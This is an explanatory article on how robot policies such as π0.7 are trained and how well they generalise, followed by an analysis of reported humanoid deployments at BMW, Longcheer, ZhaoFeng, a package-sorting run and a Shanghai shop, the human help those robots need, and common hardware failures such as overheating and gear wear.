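People first record demonstrations. An operator moves a copy of the robot's arms, or a pair of hand controllers, and the robot follows. A computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands at every instant.

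The developers then take a neural network that can already handle images and text. Google introduced this approach in July 2023 with its RT-2 model, as Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near some photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although no robot recording had included her, because the model had learned to match her name to her face from internet data. It needed the robot recordings only to learn the movement. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

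To this the developers add a smaller network, with 860 million parameters, that produces the movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the training goal as making this quantity as large as possible, averaged over all the recordings:

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, C)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a series of movements, a is the movements in the recording, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the instruction and any other context. Training adjusts the network until it would probably make the same movements as the recorded robot in the same situation.

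The policy outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 before the policy produces a new series from fresh images, so the plan changes two or three times a second. A simple controller pulls each joint towards its target as a spring would.

A policy that produced the average of its demonstrations would often fail. If half of the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would go straight through the cup. π0.7 avoids this by starting each series from random numbers and refining them in five passes into one plausible movement, either left or right.

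Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on a few hours of demonstrations of one task. The eight hours of sock demonstrations were fine-tuning data.

Imitation has a limit, though, because operators are slow and clumsy when they steer a robot remotely. With reinforcement learning, which developers also use for walking, a robot can outperform them because it learns from its own attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It then trained π0.7, a single general model, partly on recordings of the specialists' attempts. π0.7 matched all of the specialists, and it built more boxes and folded more of the varied laundry per hour than they did.

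Its training data also included many failures, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. To prevent this, the developers labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models on laundry, with and without labels, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance when they were labelled, but could make the robot worse when they were not. Being able to use worse recordings matters for cost, because a robot at work produces mediocre ones all day for almost nothing.

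### From a model to a working robot

Physical Intelligence has not named a successor to π0.7. In October 2026 it began letting outside companies train its latest models over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Jobs for these models include loading trucks with an autonomous wheel loader and working in commercial kitchens. One customer, Almond, wants its two-armed robot to build copies of itself. After four days of work with the service, the robot could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. This is one small step of many in building a robot, but four days is very fast.

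Customers all go through much the same cycle of recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next. People still do most of this work, such as noticing that an ingredient keeps falling out of the scoop and working out which demonstrations would help.

Most of these robots also get their commands from a distant data centre. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* points out that even a half-second delay could cause a serious accident, and that Sunday Robotics moved its software onto the robot because home Wi-Fi was too unreliable. A robot that repairs a data centre would also need to run its own software, because if it got its commands over the data centre's network, it would stop when that network failed.

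### New rooms, new robots and new tasks

A repair robot would constantly meet things that nobody had shown it. Roboticists call the ability to handle them generalisation, and some kinds of novelty are much easier to handle than others.

New surroundings are now the easiest change for robots to handle. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that this problem is basically solved, at least at his company. Different objects are harder. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not manage one with buckles. Galbot, a Chinese company whose robot picks boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse, had to train the robot on every new product. The training took only five minutes per product, so it would be a small obstacle in a building with a few hundred kinds of spare part, as long as someone noticed when a new part arrived.

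Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in several kinds of unfamiliar situations. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It could also follow instructions that contradicted its training data. Robots in that data always put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin, but π0.7 could do the reverse when told to. Earlier models tended to sort the items the usual way despite the instruction.

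The company had recorded laundry folding on small, light arms. In the most striking test, it had π0.7 fold shirts with large industrial arms, for which there was no folding data. π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten very experienced operators who also knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the large ones. These were first attempts, and the operators would probably have improved with practice. The result is still useful because people could teach skills on cheap arms and transfer them to strong ones.

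Generalisation is weakest on completely new tasks. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, but it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single command. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent when a person gave step-by-step instructions. The developers could then train a second policy on those instructions to generate the robot's next instruction. On five tasks, this worked about as well as human guidance, and nobody had to record any new movements.

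Ai and colleagues accept that, with so much training data, they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to the model. The Decoder reports that the company found only two episodes in the data relevant to the air fryer task. Ai and colleagues put success rates often above 90 per cent for familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Exame adds that robotics lacks widely accepted standard tests, so outsiders struggle to compare different companies' models. Holson's lists partly fill this gap, but they record only whether a robot has ever done a task.

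Companies have also sharply cut the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In August 2026, about a week after Generalist announced its model that learns from one demonstration, Skild AI said that its S1 model could also learn a new task of up to ten minutes from a single video. That is a large improvement on 176 examples for one sock. If it holds up across many kinds of work, a robot could learn a repair by watching a technician do it once. It is unclear how reliably the robot would then do the repair, because one demonstration in which everything goes well shows few of the ways the task can go wrong.

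According to Understanding Robots, customers often need to fine-tune a model because tasks and robot bodies vary so much. A startup called Dream Labs offers a model that needs no fine-tuning, but only for fixed robots with two arms.

### Why long jobs are hard

Holson's tasks take a person a few minutes at most, while rebuilding an engine takes hours. Even if no single step is difficult, the chance of failing at least one grows with the number of steps.

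Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any failure ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

If steps fail independently and one failed step means a failed job, a robot that succeeds at 98 per cent of steps would complete only about 36 per cent of 50-step jobs. To complete 90 per cent of them, it would need to succeed at about 99.8 per cent of steps.

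People don't work like this, however. Someone who drops a screw picks it up and tries again. Suppose that the robot notices a failure, and can still undo it, with probability d, and that it then gets one more attempt. The chance of completing a step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × d × p

The first term covers success on the first attempt, and the second covers a failure that the robot catches and corrects. The table shows the result for a 50-step job with p = 0.98.

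| Share of failures the robot catches and can undo | Success per step | Success for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.0% | 36% |
| half | 99.0% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 89% |
| all | 99.96% | 98% |

So a robot that catches its mistakes can do long jobs without being any more skilful at each step. Further retries help much less. With unlimited attempts and d = 0.9, the success rate rises only from 89 to 90 per cent, because nearly all the remaining failures are ones the robot missed or could not undo, such as a broken egg or a snapped connector on a circuit board.

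The calculation overstates the success rate because it assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that fails because it has never handled this type of screw will probably fail again. If the second attempt works only half the time, the success rate falls from 89 per cent to 58. Success also falls as jobs get longer. A robot that completes 89 per cent of 50-step jobs would complete only about 31 per cent of 500-step jobs.

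Robots can learn to recover from errors, but they need training data that shows recovery. Good demonstrations show only the task going well, so a robot that drifts slightly off course ends up in a position missing from its training data, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. This is one reason to train on failures. The data for π0.7 includes moments when a person took over from a robot that was failing, which show how to get back to a good position.

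Memory is a separate limit. π0.7 takes in at most six past images from each camera, one second apart, so on images alone it has only a few seconds of memory. That is enough to fold a shirt, since the state of the shirt is visible, but not for a repair in which the robot has to know whether it has switched off the power. A robot's sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far too much for the model to take in directly, so Physical Intelligence compresses older observations into text. Understanding AI reports that this extends the memory to about 15 minutes.

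Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, is not worried about this. He thinks robotics companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general-purpose AI models. This seems plausible, since such models already manage software projects that take much longer than a day. Understanding AI objects that planning and doing are hard to separate, because people often change the plan because of something they learn during the job. A mechanic who feels that a bolt is about to shear will stop and get oil. A planning model can only adjust like this if the policy reports what happened, and a robot without a sense of force might have nothing to report until the bolt broke.

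### Will more data be enough?

Most developers attribute the remaining problems largely to a shortage of data. Physical Intelligence has to create its own data, according to the interview in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Real-world actions are slower and more expensive to record than text or images (Newsday, 2025).

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between this and the data available for robots a "100,000-year data gap". Holson says each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. If eight hours of data are enough for one sock on one table, three such steps would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one operator. A company could afford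 that for one valuable task, but not for each of the thousands of tasks in a power station.

One alternative is to train on video of people instead. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of video from wearable cameras, equivalent to about 170 years of waking life. Using more of this video raised the success rate in precise manufacturing tasks from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, with no change to the later robot-specific training. With 13 minutes of additional data, the model could use a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap.

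This is strong evidence that video helps, and it counts against Brooks's view that video leaves out too much to be useful. It fits less well with the project in which 10,000 hours of glove recordings beat 2 million hours of web video, but a head-mounted camera shows the hands much better than most web video does. On Goldberg's scale, 170 years is only about one six-hundredth of the gap. But nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do, and a five-year-old child can open most doors after less than 30,000 hours awake.

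Robots could also collect the data while they work. Goldberg argues that engineers should use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, and then learn from what the robots record. If 120,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of experience every year.

However, much of that experience would repeat the same few movements. To test how much this matters, Ai and colleagues removed a fifth of their data. The model did about as well as before on new tasks when they removed a random fifth, but much worse when they removed the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks. A hundred thousand robots that move boxes would therefore teach a model little about pumps.

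More data will probably close most of the gap for short, common tasks, given how quickly robots got through Holson's first list. It would help less with repair, because some faults are rare. Technicians replace failed fans every day, so that job would be easy to record. But a valve that seizes once in 20 years would appear in hardly any recordings, and the robot would have to rely on what it had learned from other valves.

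## Humanoid robots working whole shifts in factories and a shop

Factory work is almost the opposite of Holson's chores. The robot has only one short task to learn, but must repeat it thousands of times at the pace of the line. Since 2025 several companies have put humanoids into such jobs and published figures, but the companies measure different things and report far more about output than about the people who stood by to help.

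### Sheet metal at BMW

Figure AI had its Figure 02 humanoids load sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Each robot took parts from a rack and placed three on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. It had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds, and a full cycle could take 84 seconds. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 running hours, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars over 11 months.

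Those 11 months included a good deal of practice. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot worked only outside production hours until some time in March 2025, although Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had boasted in February of a "fleet" at work. Two robots shared the job, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), but the spokesperson said that only one worked at any given time. With one robot at a time working ten hours a day, five days a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks, or about half a year.

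The robot's speed is less clear because Figure does not publish the cycle time it achieved. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84. The robot may have finished each cycle in 84 seconds and then waited for the next car, or it may have taken longer than 84 seconds.

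Figure also leaves out the results for its two other targets, which were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift. A shift had about 240 cycles, so a robot that only just met the first target would get two or three wrong per shift. It could meet the second target only if it corrected its own mistakes or somebody straightened the parts without stopping it. Centrum.cz reports that the people around the robot dealt with irregularities outside its assignment.

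BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Torka describes the next job in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The newer Figure 03 takes unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This is harder because the parts no longer start in a known position.

### Tablets at Longcheer

The Chinese company AGIBOT has published the highest success rate. Its G2 robot, which has two arms on a wheeled base, tests tablet computers at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer's factory in Nanchang. The robot picks a tablet off a conveyor belt, puts it into a test cabinet and sorts it as good or faulty. AGIBOT broadcast this work live for six days in June 2026. Afterwards, AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99 per cent. It did not give the number of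 robots or human helpers.

etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026) reports that eight robots had worked for just over 22 hours by the end of the second day. The shift ran from 8 in the morning to 7 in the evening, so the line operated for 22 hours over two days, while eight robots could have logged 176 hours between them. AGIBOT was therefore counting the hours the line operated, not the combined hours of the robots. Its 64 hours correspond to about 512 robot-hours if all eight robots worked throughout. The number of tasks is large because each tablet goes through four kinds of test, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), and loading a tablet for one test seems to count as one task.

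AGIBOT's success rate of 99.99 per cent in 64,828 tasks means about six or seven failures, most of them in the first two days. After those two days the company gave a rate of 99.97 per cent for 23,384 tasks, which is already about seven failures. Allowing for rounding, the robots failed at most three times in the more than 41,000 tasks of the last four days.

On the first afternoon, according to AGIBOT, a robot sent a request to the conveyor belt, but the belt did not respond in time and the previous tablet stayed where it was. The robot then put the next tablet on top of it. An AGIBOT project director told etnet that this was friction between two industrial systems, not an error by the robot. That may be why *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播* (高, 2026) still gives AGIBOT's success rate for that day as 100 per cent.

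Whoever was at fault, the stacked tablets required manual intervention, according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. The robot signalled the fault, moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. It could have done the same in a factory without people, but the two tablets would have stayed where they were.

People also did a lot of work before the broadcast. Soha's *Chuyện lạ trong một nhà máy ở Trung Quốc* reports that the robots trained for more than four months. Engineers first tested them on an exact digital copy of the line, then on a secondary line, and then for a week on the main line when it was idle. Zhang reports that the engineers fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that made robots collide. An earlier release by AGIBOT (2026) states that integrating the robots into the line took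 36 hours, which can only refer to the last step. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application.

The robots have reached 80 to 90 per cent of a person's efficiency. AGIBOT now wants them to run for a month with only one small fault. At the June rate they would have about 30 faults a month, so they would need to become about 30 times more reliable.

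### Bearings at ZhaoFeng

Humanoid robots from the Chinese company Leju Robotics load parts into machines at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings for cars. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that, after a year, 15 of Leju's Kuavo robots work at 15 stations and have accumulated about 1,000 hours, handled more than 60,000 parts and kept their success rate above 98 per cent.

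The 1,000 hours are almost certainly the total for all 15 robots. A Kuavo needs 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, so it could handle nearly 100 an hour. If each robot had worked 1,000 hours, it would have handled only four parts an hour. If 1,000 hours is the total, the rate is a plausible 60 parts an hour. Each robot then worked an average of 67 hours in the year, or about eight shifts. Perhaps most of the robots arrived late in the year, but either way, this is much less experience than "a year in operation" suggests.

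A success rate of 98 per cent allows up to 1,200 failures in 60,000 parts, compared with six at AGIBOT's 99.99 per cent. At 1,200, there would be more than one failure for every hour a robot worked. City News Service does not report who dealt with them. It says the robots met the required mean time between failures (the average time before a machine breaks down) but does not give the figure.

A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, and a fixed robot arm can do it in 10. A Kuavo would have to work for 20 hours to match a person's eight-hour shift. ZhaoFeng wants to cut the robots' loading time to 15 seconds. Humanoids make sense there mainly because small manufacturers change products often, and a fixed arm cannot simply continue working after the tools change.

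### Packages in San Jose

In May 2026 Figure streamed its Figure 03 robots sorting packages for 200 hours. They had to find the barcode on each package and place it face down on a conveyor belt. According to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), Figure reported about 249,560 packages. That is one every 2.9 seconds. Three robots took part, and one stopped after about 7 hours 44 minutes and 10,000 packages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?*. That robot's rate was almost the same as the rate for the whole run, so the three must have taken turns and worked 200 hours between them.

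Figure also held a ten-hour contest in which a robot nearly matched a person's speed on a simple task. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* reports that the robot handled 12,732 packages and the person, who took breaks for lunch and the toilet, handled 12,924.

The robots worked for the full 200 hours without a hardware problem, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. However, they sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a plastic bag, as techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports. Vedomosti's reporter saw two wrongly placed boxes in five minutes. A robot handles just over 100 packages in that time, so the error rate would be about 2 per cent, or nearly 5,000 errors over the whole run. Five minutes is a very small sample, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

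Nobody had to deal with these errors, because the run took place in Figure's own building. techAU reports that the belt looped back and tipped the same packages into the chute again. In a real depot, a package with its barcode facing up would miss the scanner and somebody would have to retrieve it.

Some viewers suspected that people were steering the robots, which Figure denies. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, the company says a robot that gets stuck can reset itself, and one with a fault can leave the belt and let another take over. If this works as described, it removes two common reasons for calling a person, although somebody still has to repair the faulty robot.

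The table puts the four deployments on the same footing. The robot-hours and failures are estimates from the published figures.

| Deployment | Hours reported | Robot-hours | Work done | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | 1,250 | 90,000 parts | not published | up to 300 cycles if the robot met its target |
| AGIBOT G2 at Longcheer | 64 | about 512 | 64,828 tasks | 99.99% | 6 or 7 |
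| Leju Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | 1,000 | probably 1,000 | 60,000 parts | above 98% | up to 1,200 |
| Figure 03, packages | 200 | 200 | 249,560 packages | not published | perhaps 5,000 |

Results from other companies are closer to ZhaoFeng's than to Longcheer's. Vedomosti reports success rates of about 98 per cent for Agility Robotics' Digit in warehouses and 96 per cent for Apptronik's Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz. Some companies publish even less. Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions, but Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, notes that the company declined to say how many parts they sorted.

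### Twenty-four hours in a shop

AGIBOT tried the same model of robot in a much less orderly place, a convenience store in Shanghai. Six G2 robots staffed the store from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026 until 10 a.m. the next day, while more than two million people watched online. The earliest detailed account, ITHome's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正*, relays AGIBOT's own figures and its verdict on each robot. The company treated the robots as shop assistants on probation and passed four of the six.

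Together they completed 1,730 tasks. They greeted 683 customers, fetched 369 items, made 147 coffees, served 126 hot snacks, cleaned tables 128 times, and checked or restocked shelves 277 times. Greetings make up 40 per cent of the total and require no manipulation. Each robot completed about 12 tasks an hour, compared with about 127 at the Longcheer factory, although in a shop the customers largely set the pace.

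Accounts of the two failures have changed somewhat as they were retold. In Neely's version, one robot met a full rubbish bin, could not get around it, and walked out. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* also places the bin on the robot's route. But according to ITHome, AGIBOT said only that the cleaning robot found the bin full during the night, left its planned route and ran out of the shop. The G2 has wheels, so it must have rolled out. Nothing in that account suggests that the bin was in the way. The robot had more probably come to use the bin and had no suitable next step when it was full.

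The other robot failed at restocking, though it seems to have kept working for the whole shift. AGIBOT complained that the robot showed too little initiative and could not keep up with the shop's turnover. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) adds that the robot did not judge how much was missing from the shelves. So it seems to have had more trouble deciding when to restock and with what than putting goods on a shelf.

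World Journal's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」* describes how the robots handled deliberate disruptions. Testers mixed ordinary cola with sugar-free cola, jumbled the chewing gum, and blocked the aisle with a cardboard box or by standing in it. The robots picked out the right cola, sorted the gum and steered around the box and the people. Their ability to avoid unexpected obstacles is another reason to doubt that the bin simply blocked the cleaning robot.

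ITHome reports that the G2 improves from its own experience in the shop, without human demonstrations or debugging. However, Qubit points out that AGIBOT did not disclose how many people it took to get the robots working, or what maintenance cost. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 24 hours the robots worked without human help.

### What the factory had removed

Roboticists call a workplace structured if its layout, objects and sequence of events are known in advance, and unstructured otherwise. Longcheer's factory is more structured than the shop in several ways, and the position of the objects may be the least important of them. According to Soha, the G2 can use its cameras and force sensors to straighten a tablet that lies crooked. A conventional arm that relies on fixed coordinates would report an error.

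Objects vary much less in the factory than in the shop. The tablets are flat, rigid and nearly identical. In the shop, according to World Journal, a piece of cake slips if the robot grips it too lightly and may be crushed if it grips too hard. A bag of sweets held at a slightly wrong angle catches on the bag next to it when the robot hangs it up.

Longcheer's robots also never have to work out what needs doing. The belt delivers the next tablet, and the test cabinet exchanges messages with the robot and determines whether the tablet is good. Faulty tablets leave by a separate exit. The restocking robot, by contrast, got no message when a shelf was half empty, so it had to notice the gap, judge whether it mattered and choose what to fetch.

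Finally, a person in the factory handles anything unusual. Full bins are common, but changing the bag is a new job for the robot, which has to take the bag out, tie it, carry it somewhere and put in a new one. A longer version of this job is on Holson's second list of challenges, which robots have not yet solved.

Even small differences between workplaces can make robots fail. Vedomosti cites a Reuters report about a robot that learned an operation at one station but failed at the next, where the equipment, the arrangement of parts and the lighting were slightly different. Manufacturing Dive describes a sorting robot whose suction gripper tore the label off the first package it touched at a customer's site. The glue was still fresh, whereas the labels on the laboratory's boxes had been on for weeks. ZhaoFeng's robots could not hold parts steadily when they arrived, and fixing this took about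 15,000 practice grasps.

Engineers can deal with such problems one at a time, as the 60 fixes at Longcheer show. They can also build a workplace to suit the robot. The robotics company Galbot opened a shop in Shanghai whose only employee is a robot, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026). In the 9-square-metre capsule, the robot takes drinks from the shelf and puts them on a counter. This setup avoids many of the problems AGIBOT's robots had, but the shop does less than a normal one.

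Repair is more like the work in AGIBOT's shop than the work on the tablet line. A technician usually starts with a symptom and has to find out what needs doing, and the repair often creates further jobs. High success rates at loading a test cabinet are therefore weak evidence that robots can do repairs. They are much better evidence that robots can do production work, since a large part of factory work is loading and unloading machines.

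### Human help outside the figures

The helper at Longcheer stood next to the robot, but a remote helper is easier to overlook. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee steer the robot through chores it could not yet do. Before the launch, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal saw NEO fetch water and load a dishwasher while a person steered it the whole time. These sessions give 1X training data, so NEO may come to need fewer of them. But steering the robot through a chore takes a person at least as long as doing the chore directly.

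Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a much lighter kind of help. A car that is unsure what to do, for example at a blocked road, can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 such assistants on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or for somewhat fewer if some cars were parked.

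Remote advice does not help with everything. A Waymo car cannot leave if a passenger has left a door open, and in Atlanta the company has paid delivery couriers to close doors. Other people recover cars that have stopped in the road. The car has no hands to do these jobs itself, though they take only a minute or two once somebody is there.

Other companies are more open about the division of labour. Customers in Shenzhen can book a home-cleaning robot that comes with a human cleaner. The robot wipes tables and picks up rubbish while the person does the work that needs judgement, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026).

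AGIBOT has proposed a measure that would make some of this visible. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes the "Worken", which AGIBOT defines as effective intelligent work hours:

effective hours = active robots × autonomous hours × output ratio

The output ratio compares the work done with a benchmark for the task. If the benchmark is a human worker, the eight robots at Longcheer would score about 8 × 64 × 0.85 = 435 effective hours in six days, and ZhaoFeng's robots would score about 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 effective hours in a year. Effective hours are a fairer comparison than either company's headline figures. Only autonomous hours count, so a teleoperated robot would score zero.

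But the measure leaves out the time people spend helping the robots. Eight robots with one person watching them would get the same score as eight robots with eight people watching. Working out how much labour the robots have replaced would mean subtracting the helpers' hours, which none of the companies in the table publishes.

### How many robots one helper can serve

Only two numbers are needed for a rough estimate of how many helpers a group of robots needs. Suppose that each robot needs r interventions per hour of work, and that each takes a helper t hours, including the time to get there. One robot then takes up r × t of a helper's time, and a helper can serve

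N = u / (r × t)

robots, where u is the share of the time that the helper can be busy. It has to be below 1, because interventions come at random and robots would otherwise queue for help. The table uses 0.7.

Longcheer had six or seven failures in about 512 robot-hours, or about one every 80 hours. At ZhaoFeng's success rate, there could be up to 1.2 failures an hour. The middle row is for a hypothetical robot that needs help once in an eight-hour shift.

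| Interventions | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 80 hours (Longcheer) | 1,680 robots | 336 robots | 56 robots |
| one in 8 hours | 168 robots | 33 robots | 5 robots |
| 1.2 an hour (ZhaoFeng, at worst) | 17 robots | 3 robots | less than one |

The length of each intervention matters as much as how often one is needed. A robot that fails once a shift next to a helper takes less labour to look after than one that fails once a week a three-hour drive away. This favours large buildings full of robots over scattered sites such as telephone poles and small substations.

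The estimates are probably too favourable to the robots. They are based on one intervention per failed task and no other help, but people also charge, clean, repair and retrain the robots. AGIBOT's April release gives only an upper limit of 4 per cent for downtime at Longcheer, or 26 minutes in an 11-hour shift. If downtime were close to that limit and a person spent all of it working on the robot, one helper could serve only about 17 robots, even though they almost never fail at a task.

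The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but one event can cause many at once. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time, and some stood in the road while they waited for an answer. A company that employs just enough helpers for a normal day will have far too few during an event like this.

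Still, the best case in the table would save a lot of labour. If a million robots were as reliable as those at Longcheer and each intervention took 10 minutes, about 3,000 helpers on duty at any time could look after them. Staffing those shifts around the clock would take some 13,000 employees.

The robots would still need those people. If no helper came and every failure blocked one workstation for good, half of the stations would be out of use after about 55 hours, or five working days, at Longcheer's failure rate. To keep half of them open for a year of such shifts, the robots would have to clear about 98 or 99 of every 100 blockages themselves.

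## What breaks in robots, and what they can repair themselves

AGIBOT's robots at Longcheer needed little help because they almost never failed at a task. But a failed task usually delays work by a few minutes, while a fault in a robot's body can stop it from working for hours or days. How well robots could manage without people therefore depends on how often they break and how much of the repair work they can do.

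### Faults in working robots

Agility Robotics had a hard-to-find fault in a few of its Digit humanoids. After working at customers' sites for a while, they began to fall over when they crouched because one leg stopped working. The leg worked again as soon as the robot stood up. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time. Eventually, crouching disconnected a cable and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short test would have missed it.

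Overheating is a more familiar problem, at least in the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that many laboratories use. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a G1 could previously carry a light box for at most five minutes before it had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest, or between 2.7 and 4.8 hours in an eight-hour shift. Other makers' robots may do better, since Unitree saves money on components.

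In November 2026 a G1 overheated during a competition to climb more than 3,100 steps on Mount Tai in China, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. According to *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher* (de Boer, 2026), Unitree suggested that nobody had tuned the robot for the event, and no one has published which part overheated.

At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Figure AI explains that the forearm has to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space that is hard to cool. It also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that moved with the wrist. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next robot. The company calls the number of hardware failures "minimal" but does not give the figure.

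Other companies worry about moving cables too. The Hindustan Times reports that Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends.

Some faults appear only after hours of use. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) describes a robot that plays tabletop games. Its developers traced 11 failures to hardware, such as an imprecise grip, and 9 to errors in perception or reasoning. Hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous running. Twenty failures is a small sample, but almost any demonstration would be too short to reveal a decline that starts in the sixth hour.

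### Why motors overheat

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the electric current I, and the resistance R of its windings turns some of the power into heat:

heat per second = I²R

Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat. A motor also needs current to hold a load still, so a robot's knee motors keep heating up while it holds a crouch. In 2025 researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies an operator's posture. They reported that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially in tasks that required crouching.

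A motor under constant load warms quickly at first and then more slowly, until it loses heat as fast as it produces it:

T = T_final × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

T is how far the motor is above room temperature after a time t, T_final is the value at which T would settle, and τ measures how slowly the motor warms up. Suppose τ is 15 minutes and the robot has to stop when T reaches 80 degrees in a knee motor. If T_final is 40 degrees during normal walking, the robot can walk for as long as its battery lasts. If carrying a heavy box with bent knees doubles the torque, T_final rises to 160 degrees and the motor reaches its limit after about 10 minutes. A 10-minute rest lowers T only to 41 degrees, so the robot can then work for just 6 minutes before it has to stop again. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to what operators of the G1 report.

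Very little of a robot's energy goes into useful movement. The route on Mount Tai climbed about 620 metres, and lifting a 35-kilogram robot that far takes 0.06 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a laptop battery holds. Nearly all the other energy the robot drew from its battery turned into heat, much of it inside the motors. Larger motors, better cooling and straighter knees all help, and Unitree has already improved the G1 a good deal, so overheating looks like a problem engineers can solve.

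### Wear, fatigue and batteries

Gear teeth slide over each other under load and slowly lose material. In the simplest model of wear, the lost volume is

V = k × F × s / H

where F is the force between the surfaces, s the distance they slide, H the hardness of the softer one, and k a constant that depends on the materials and the lubricant. A strong robot that works all day therefore wears its gears quickly. The wear makes the joint loose. If the teeth on a shoulder gear with a radius of 40 millimetres lose 0.05 millimetres, a hand 600 millimetres away can wobble by 0.75 millimetres. That hardly matters for a box, but it could matter for a small electrical connector.

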